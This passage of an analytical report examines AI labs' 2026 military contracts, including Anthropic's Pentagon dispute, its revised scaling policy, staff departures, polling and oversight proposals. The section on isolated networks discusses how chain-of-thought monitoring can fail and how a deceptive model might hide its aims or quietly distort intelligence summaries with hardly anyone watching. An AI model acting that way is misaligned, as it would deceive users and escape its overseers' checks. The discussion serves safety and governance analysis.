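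The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in February 2026 Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, and the investor Keith Rabois backed the military's decision on Anthropic, while Anthropic employees cheered their own company online. Luckey sells weapons and the employees work for Anthropic, so their reactions are not good evidence of what technology workers in general thought.

### Who moved where

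The best figures on moves between labs predate the dispute. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which found that eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way. The ratio for moves from DeepMind to Anthropic was almost eleven to one. A small company that is hiring quickly usually gains more people from its larger rivals than it loses to them, which probably explains part of the difference. But Anthropic's advantage cannot have come from its stand against the Pentagon, because it had not yet taken one. By then it had been working with Palantir for more than six months, and its military business had evidently not put these engineers off.

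The refusal in February 2026 seems to have added to this advantage. Bobrowsky (2026), in *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, called it a "momentary advantage" in the competition for staff. Her article appeared in the Wall Street Journal less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its deal, too early to tell how long the advantage would last. According to a summary of it by Low (2026), high-level employees had resigned from OpenAI since the deal and cited their values, but this is evidence about only a few prominent people. None of the companies seems to have published the data that would settle the question, such as how many people applied each month, how many turned down an offer, and why. Dow did publish its interview counts from the 1960s, though they had the same weakness.

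People often resign for several reasons, so a fair test would have to separate the effect of a military contract from the effects of pay, project delays and start-up offers. It would compare people with similar offers and projects at two labs, only one of which had signed a contract, but no such comparison is public.

The closest thing to a test of pay against values came in the summer of 2025, when Meta offered some researchers at rival labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic told its employees it would not change their pay. Several dozen people left OpenAI for Meta but only two left Anthropic, according to Nasha Niva, a news site that summarised Bobrowsky's article. OpenAI had more staff, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Anthropic's employees may have stayed out of loyalty to its safety mission, or because they expected their shares to rise in value.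 Meta made these offers before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, so they cannot show how the refusal affected its ability to recruit or keep staff.

Defence employers have been looking for people who can use these companies' models. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, carried 88 advertisements mentioning Anthropic or Claude in the first quarter of 2026, against 89 in all of 2025, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department*. Of those 88, 61 also mentioned OpenAI. The advertisements suggest that experience with these models is useful for getting a defence job, but they don't measure whether people want to work at Anthropic or OpenAI. Employers may also have written many of them before the Pentagon excluded Claude.

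### Does objectionable work cost more?

Economists have studied whether employers must pay more for work that people think is wrong. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), Robert Frank asked students to choose between pairs of similar jobs, such as writing advertisements for a cigarette brand or for a cancer charity. Most preferred the charity at equal pay, and many wanted thousands of dollars more a year to take the cigarette job. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys, laboratory experiments and labour-market data. They found that work people consider immoral tends to pay more, and that those least troubled by acting immorally are more likely to take it.

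Neither study was about AI researchers, and many people do not think military work is immoral. Someone who believes she is protecting her country may accept lower pay to do it. The extra cost to a company also depends on how many willing people it can find. If a lab needs 50 engineers for a logistics project and 900 of its 1,000 engineers have no objection, it can staff the project without paying anyone more. But if it needs the particular researcher who designed the model, and she objects, she may refuse at any salary.

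This helps explain why Google could sign its classified contract despite a thousand signatures, and why Turner tried to recruit Jeff Dean rather than another hundred engineers. It also means a company's wage bill is a bad measure of how a contract affects its staff, because the bill doesn't change if people with fewer qualms replace the objectors at the same salaries.

### What the public thinks

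The clearest poll on the Anthropic dispute predates any Pentagon penalty. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, polled 1,976 American adults online on 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline. It found that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% thought companies should be required to give the military full access. Support for allowing restrictions was 58% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans.

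The wording probably helped Anthropic, because the option to allow restrictions mentioned bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses that most respondents disliked. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, and 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, a view close to Amodei's argument. A question about an officer who needs a company's permission while drones are approaching might have produced a very different answer.

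Among respondents who knew about the dispute, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security. Morning Consult's summary of the main findings gives 47% and 29%, perhaps because it includes people who had not heard of the dispute. Republicans who knew about it leaned slightly the other way, 44% to 39%. But 56% of all respondents had heard little or nothing about it, so many were forming an opinion as they answered.

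A company that works with the military may therefore gain some people's trust while losing others'. The 29% who would require full access presumably think better of a supplier that grants it. Some business customers may see a Pentagon contract as a sign that a product is secure and its maker will be around for years. These are reasonable guesses, but no pollster appears to have asked whether a military contract changed people's trust in a particular AI company or in its promises about safety. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and a quarter did not know.

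People outside the United States are similarly permissive about most military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents in every country rated the defence system lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

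People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support for its military use, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions barely affected overall support for the six uses, but it lowered support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because some fear what will happen if only other countries have it. Customers who worry about AI therefore may not want a company to refuse military contracts.

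### The 295% jump in ChatGPT removals

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February, the day after Altman announced the Pentagon deal, to nearly four times Friday's number. This figure, from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, is the most quoted evidence of public anger at OpenAI.

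Lee compares this with an average daily change of 9% over the previous 30 days. That figure must average rises and falls, because steady growth of 9% a day would have increased removals about thirteenfold in a month. Some large daily swings were therefore probably normal, though hardly any as large as this one. From 28 February to 3 March, removals averaged three times their earlier level, and they were still rising on the last day. The published data end that day, one day after OpenAI amended the contract, so they cannot show whether the amendment calmed users.

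Sensor Tower did not publish the number of removals, so it is hard to tell from the percentage how many users OpenAI lost. If one user in a thousand normally removes the app on a given day, a 295% rise would make it about four in a thousand. Usage figures suggest the loss was small. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

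Other figures suggest that the anger was real. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday, and ChatGPT received more than 5,000 of them on the Monday. Five-star reviews halved over the weekend, so OpenAI's supporters do not seem to have rallied to it the way some students rallied to Dow by signing up for interviews to defy the protesters. But the removal figures reflect only the people who objected, because a user who thought better of OpenAI for helping the military already had the app and could not install it again.

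Claude was already gaining users before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and the dispute probably sped up that growth. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's American App Store on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February. Anthropic said that daily sign-ups had tripled since November, according to Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026). Claude's American downloads jumped by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it reached first place. Even then, ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large.

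Deleting a free app is a much weaker signal than resigning, because it takes a few seconds and the user can keep the account and reinstall the app later. The motive is also harder to identify. Some people may have stopped believing OpenAI's promises, while others were angry with Trump, opposed the bombing of Iran that began the same day, or wanted to reward Anthropic.

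## Whether military contracts weaken a lab's other safety commitments

A user who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal may also have stopped believing OpenAI's claims about how carefully it tests its models. Alex Turner, the research scientist who left Google DeepMind over its classified contract, thinks people should reason in this way. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, criticised colleagues who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons and stayed after Google signed. "The next commitment they make is worth less," he wrote. "Eventually, it's worth nothing." He was writing about individuals, but the argument extends to companies:

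1. A company made a promise, then dropped or diluted it when keeping it became expensive.
2. Its safety promises will come under similar pressure from rivals, investors or the government.
3. A company's past behaviour under pressure is evidence of how it will behave under similar pressure in future.
4. People should therefore believe its safety promises less than they did before.

Nobody knows how much less, but invented figures can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose half of all AI companies keep 90% of their costly promises and the other half keep 40%. Someone who can't tell which kind a company is should expect it to keep a given promise 65% of the time. If it breaks one, the chance that it is the more reliable kind falls from one in two to one in seven, and the chance that it will keep its next promise falls to about 47%. Further broken promises would push that figure towards 40%, not zero.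 The argument therefore supports Turner's first sentence but not his second.

This example assumes that a company's general reliability determines whether it keeps each of its promises. Defenders of the companies can reply that promises differ too much for that. The document containing Google's AI Principles also reserved the company's right to revise them, so dropping the weapons clause was not like breaching a contract. By keeping a promise, a company could lose anything from one customer to its whole business. Courts can enforce only some promises. Different staff may also be responsible for them, since those who negotiate with the Pentagon rarely test models for dangerous abilities.

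The last point is weaker at the top of a company. Anthropic's chief executive, who negotiated with the Pentagon, is also one of the two officers who give final approval to the company's catastrophic risk assessments.

### Anthropic's two decisions in one week

On Tuesday 24 February 2026 Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities. On the same day Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to accept all lawful uses. On Thursday Amodei took a serious risk by refusing to give up two other safety promises, the exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

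Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had publicly promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model became able to help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Many people understood this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, set out what changed:

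- Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptable. It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them.
- Protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments is now a recommendation for the whole industry, not something Anthropic promises to do alone.
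- Anthropic had promised to write an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It has dropped that promise.
- It keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.
- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

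The old promise also had an exception. From 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

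No public evidence connects the revision with the Pentagon's threats, and Anthropic did not mention the dispute when it announced the new policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he must have started in early 2025, months before the argument over GenAI.mil. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) also gave a more pressing reason for the change. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

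The two events may still share a cause, because the government that threatened Anthropic was also uninterested in the regulation that might have made a joint slowdown possible. But the policy would probably have changed even without any military contract.

Anthropic gave up its old scaling policy on Tuesday that week but kept its two exceptions on Thursday, which suggests that companies can't simply be sorted into reliable and unreliable. The difference in what it stood to lose probably explains much of what happened. To keep the exceptions, Anthropic only had to decline certain work and accept the punishment. To keep the scaling policy, it might have had to stop developing its main product while its competitors carried on. This is not very reassuring, because the promises that matter most for safety concern the most powerful models, and those promises are also likely to be the hardest to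 keep.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This is close to the argument that if a careful company refuses military work, a less careful one will do it. Anthropic did not accept that argument from the Pentagon, even though rivals were willing to sign. It could say that a pause achieves little unless others pause too, whereas refusing to take part in mass surveillance is worthwhile even if another company takes part. That position is coherent, but it treats the two exceptions as limits on Anthropic's own conduct, not as a way to prevent surveillance.

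Anthropic lost some trust over the revision. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, described the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he thought people should judge a revision on its merits, because a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do things that make no one safer.

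Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit what it would not do than to leave in place a promise it would later evade. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, so they had less trust to lose than the reader who believed the employees. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

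### Resignations over wider safety concerns

Two prominent departures in autumn 2026 are also easy to misattribute to military work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* quotes him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

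Both men gave broad safety concerns as their reasons. Coxon left Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, and criticised both it and the company that had accepted them. If he was right about both, refusing the any-lawful-use clause did not make Anthropic careful in other ways. His warning about extinction was not unusual inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

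When Robinson called OpenAI's whole culture broken, he may have been thinking partly of the Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski had left the company's robotics team in March because she thought executives had settled the limits on lethal autonomy too quickly. But this is a guess, and Robinson's job gave him plenty of other things to judge the company by. His departure is more worrying for safety culture than most of the resignations over military contracts, because he worked on the reports in which OpenAI tells the public how safe its models are, but it is not evidence that selling to the Pentagon made those reports worse.

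### Monitoring on isolated networks

Military contracts can also weaken a safety commitment directly, by putting a model where its maker cannot keep that commitment. AI developers increasingly justify a model's release with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe for a particular use. A change in how people use the model can remove some of that evidence.

Turner's example is chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. It is not a perfectly accurate record, but Turner considers it one of the best ways to notice a model that is deceiving its users. He expects any credible safety case from Google DeepMind to rely heavily on it, and argues that the case would then fail in a classified deployment:

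1. The developer argues that a model with harmful aims would probably reveal them in its reasoning, and that trained people would notice.
2. Those people need access to the reasoning.
3. On an isolated military network, no data return to Google, so its staff cannot read the reasoning.
4. The military does not, by default, have people with the training to do it instead.
5. The safety case for the public version of the model therefore does not cover the military version.

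He adds that a deceptive model would have more to gain on such a network, because it might have access to powerful officials and important infrastructure with hardly anyone watching it.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. The military could train its own monitors, as Turner hopes it will, with help from the government's AI testing centre. Software inside the network could also do much of the reading. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored each request for risk, so some automated checking is possible, although the scores never reached Anthropic. Isolation also has advantages, since it would make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere or get help from other systems. Turner's argument does not establish that these deployments are dangerous, but a developer cannot simply reuse the safety case for its public product, and someone has to show that the replacement monitoring works.

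OpenAI says its arrangement avoids this problem because it runs its own classifiers in the cloud and its cleared safety researchers stay involved. It also wrote that it had earlier held off on classified work because its safeguards were not ready. If its description is accurate, OpenAI can monitor its model in ways that Anthropic could not, and more of its usual safety case should still apply.

However, OpenAI mainly addressed how the customer might use the model, saying its classifiers would let it verify that nobody crossed its red lines. Turner is worried about what the model might do without the customer knowing. A classifier designed to detect requests to track Americans would not necessarily detect a model quietly distorting an intelligence summary. OpenAI's alignment researchers might look for that kind of behaviour, but the company did not say how many researchers would do this, how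 much of the model's reasoning they could read, or whether they could stop it. The "cloud" may also be a government cloud with no link to the company's ordinary systems, in which case monitoring depends on the few employees who have clearance to work there.

Anthropic's new policy also has a gap here. In February, the company promised to describe how it monitors any model that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and noted that this risk might in time apply to models used inside governments. But in that version of the policy, the Risk Reports cover models Anthropic has released publicly and some it uses internally. A version of Claude available only to government customers does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic may also redact the reports to comply with national security restrictions. It has since revised the policy several times, most recently in version 3.4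 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "verification and validation", to support claims that nobody can verify, and that the resulting looser standards for acceptable risk endanger both soldiers and civilians. On this view, labs' safety commitments were already weak before the military contracts, and the military takes on that weakness when it buys the model. This seems too sweeping for safeguards that outsiders can attack and test, such as filters against questions about biological weapons. It is more persuasive for claims about a model's hidden aims, where even the developers disagree about what would count as proof.

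### Making a promise checkable

Anthropic, OpenAI and Turner relied on different ways to make a promise about military use hold:

| Method | What it can do | Who can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual exceptions, as Anthropic wanted | Make a forbidden use a breach of contract | The customer, and any insider who sees a breach | The supplier may never find out |
| A supplier-run safety stack, as OpenAI describes | Block a request as someone makes it | The supplier's cleared staff | It needs access to the network, and requests can hide their purpose |
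| A review body, as Turner proposed to Google | Examine a contract before the company signs it | AI employees, through a yearly report | Executives can overrule it |

The first two methods apply after a company has signed, and outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Turner wanted to make the decision to sign visible too, at least to employees. His *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) is a general version of the 25-page proposal he took to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis. It sets two standards. A person must exercise real control over each use of force, and governments may not use the company's AI to profile people in bulk data who are not already under investigation. A body of seven would check contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with governments, and one from outside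 AI, such as an expert in the law of war.

Suppose Google's sales team wants to supply software that picks out vehicles to attack in drone video. Under Turner's rules, the contract would go through these stages:

1. Google cannot sign until the body has reviewed the contract. The members have ten business days from the time they receive complete documents, and can extend this once by up to ten more.
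2. They ask whether a named officer would have enough time and information to judge each attack. If the software recommends targets too fast for that, it fails, even if an officer approves every one. Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon left this case open.
3. If the contract fails, they tell the chief scientist within two business days. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive can go ahead anyway, and must explain the decision in writing.
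4. If five of the seven members still object, they send the matter to a committee of the board, which does not have to do anything. For profiling, six must object.
5. A yearly report to all AI employees includes the number of times that executives overruled the body.

Employees would know that executives had overruled a finding, but not why. An engineer could also ask whether her own project had failed its review. If it had, and executives had overruled the finding, the company could not require her to keep working on the project. This resembles the right to refuse that DeepMind's union members want, but it would depend on the review body's finding rather than her own conscience.

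Turner's rules would also have required executives to give staff 30 days' notice before weakening or dissolving the body, and to disclose any unresolved findings at the same time. This would have made it harder for Google to drop a ban on weapons and then tell employees that nothing had changed.

On isolated networks, Turner would allow only tasks such as translation and maintenance, using narrow models that researchers had made unable to select targets or profile people. Any work closer to his two standards would have to run where the company could monitor it and suspend it within 72 hours. Google's classified contract would probably fail this test, as would many others, and Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms.

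The proposal has weaknesses even if a customer accepts it. It makes the company's conduct more visible to employees but not to the public. A company lawyer would attend every meeting to make the records legally privileged, so someone suing the company could not demand them, but the company could release any that helped its defence. The body also depends on the chief scientist, who appoints its members and can remove them. Turner designed it with Dean in mind, and Dean left Google in August. His powers would then have passed to the body's chair, whom he would have chosen.

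Turner distrusts arrangements that depend on one good person having influence, as Hassabis hoped to have at Google. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance". Kirsch still worked at the lab when Turner cited him, so this criticism did not come only from people who had given up on the company. But the two men agree mainly about the problem. Under Turner's own remedy, employees would still have to trust a chief scientist, though they would have more ways to notice if that trust was misplaced.

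Outside auditors could reduce this dependence, and Turner wants them, along with binding contracts and eventually legislation. Under the February version of its policy, Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that could do the work of top research teams and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. Williams and Freund complained that until outside review becomes more common, the company will be "grading its own homework".

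Outside auditing may soon become more common. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts into effect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

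Four of the six companies also have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The other four suppliers, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, are not among the six. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will have security clearances or examine classified deployments. If they don't examine those deployments, they could still check whether a company tests its public models as it says it does, but not whether its safeguards work in the Pentagon's classified systems. The government also has mixed interests, because it is promoting the audits while its defence department buys the models and wants fewer restrictions on them. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
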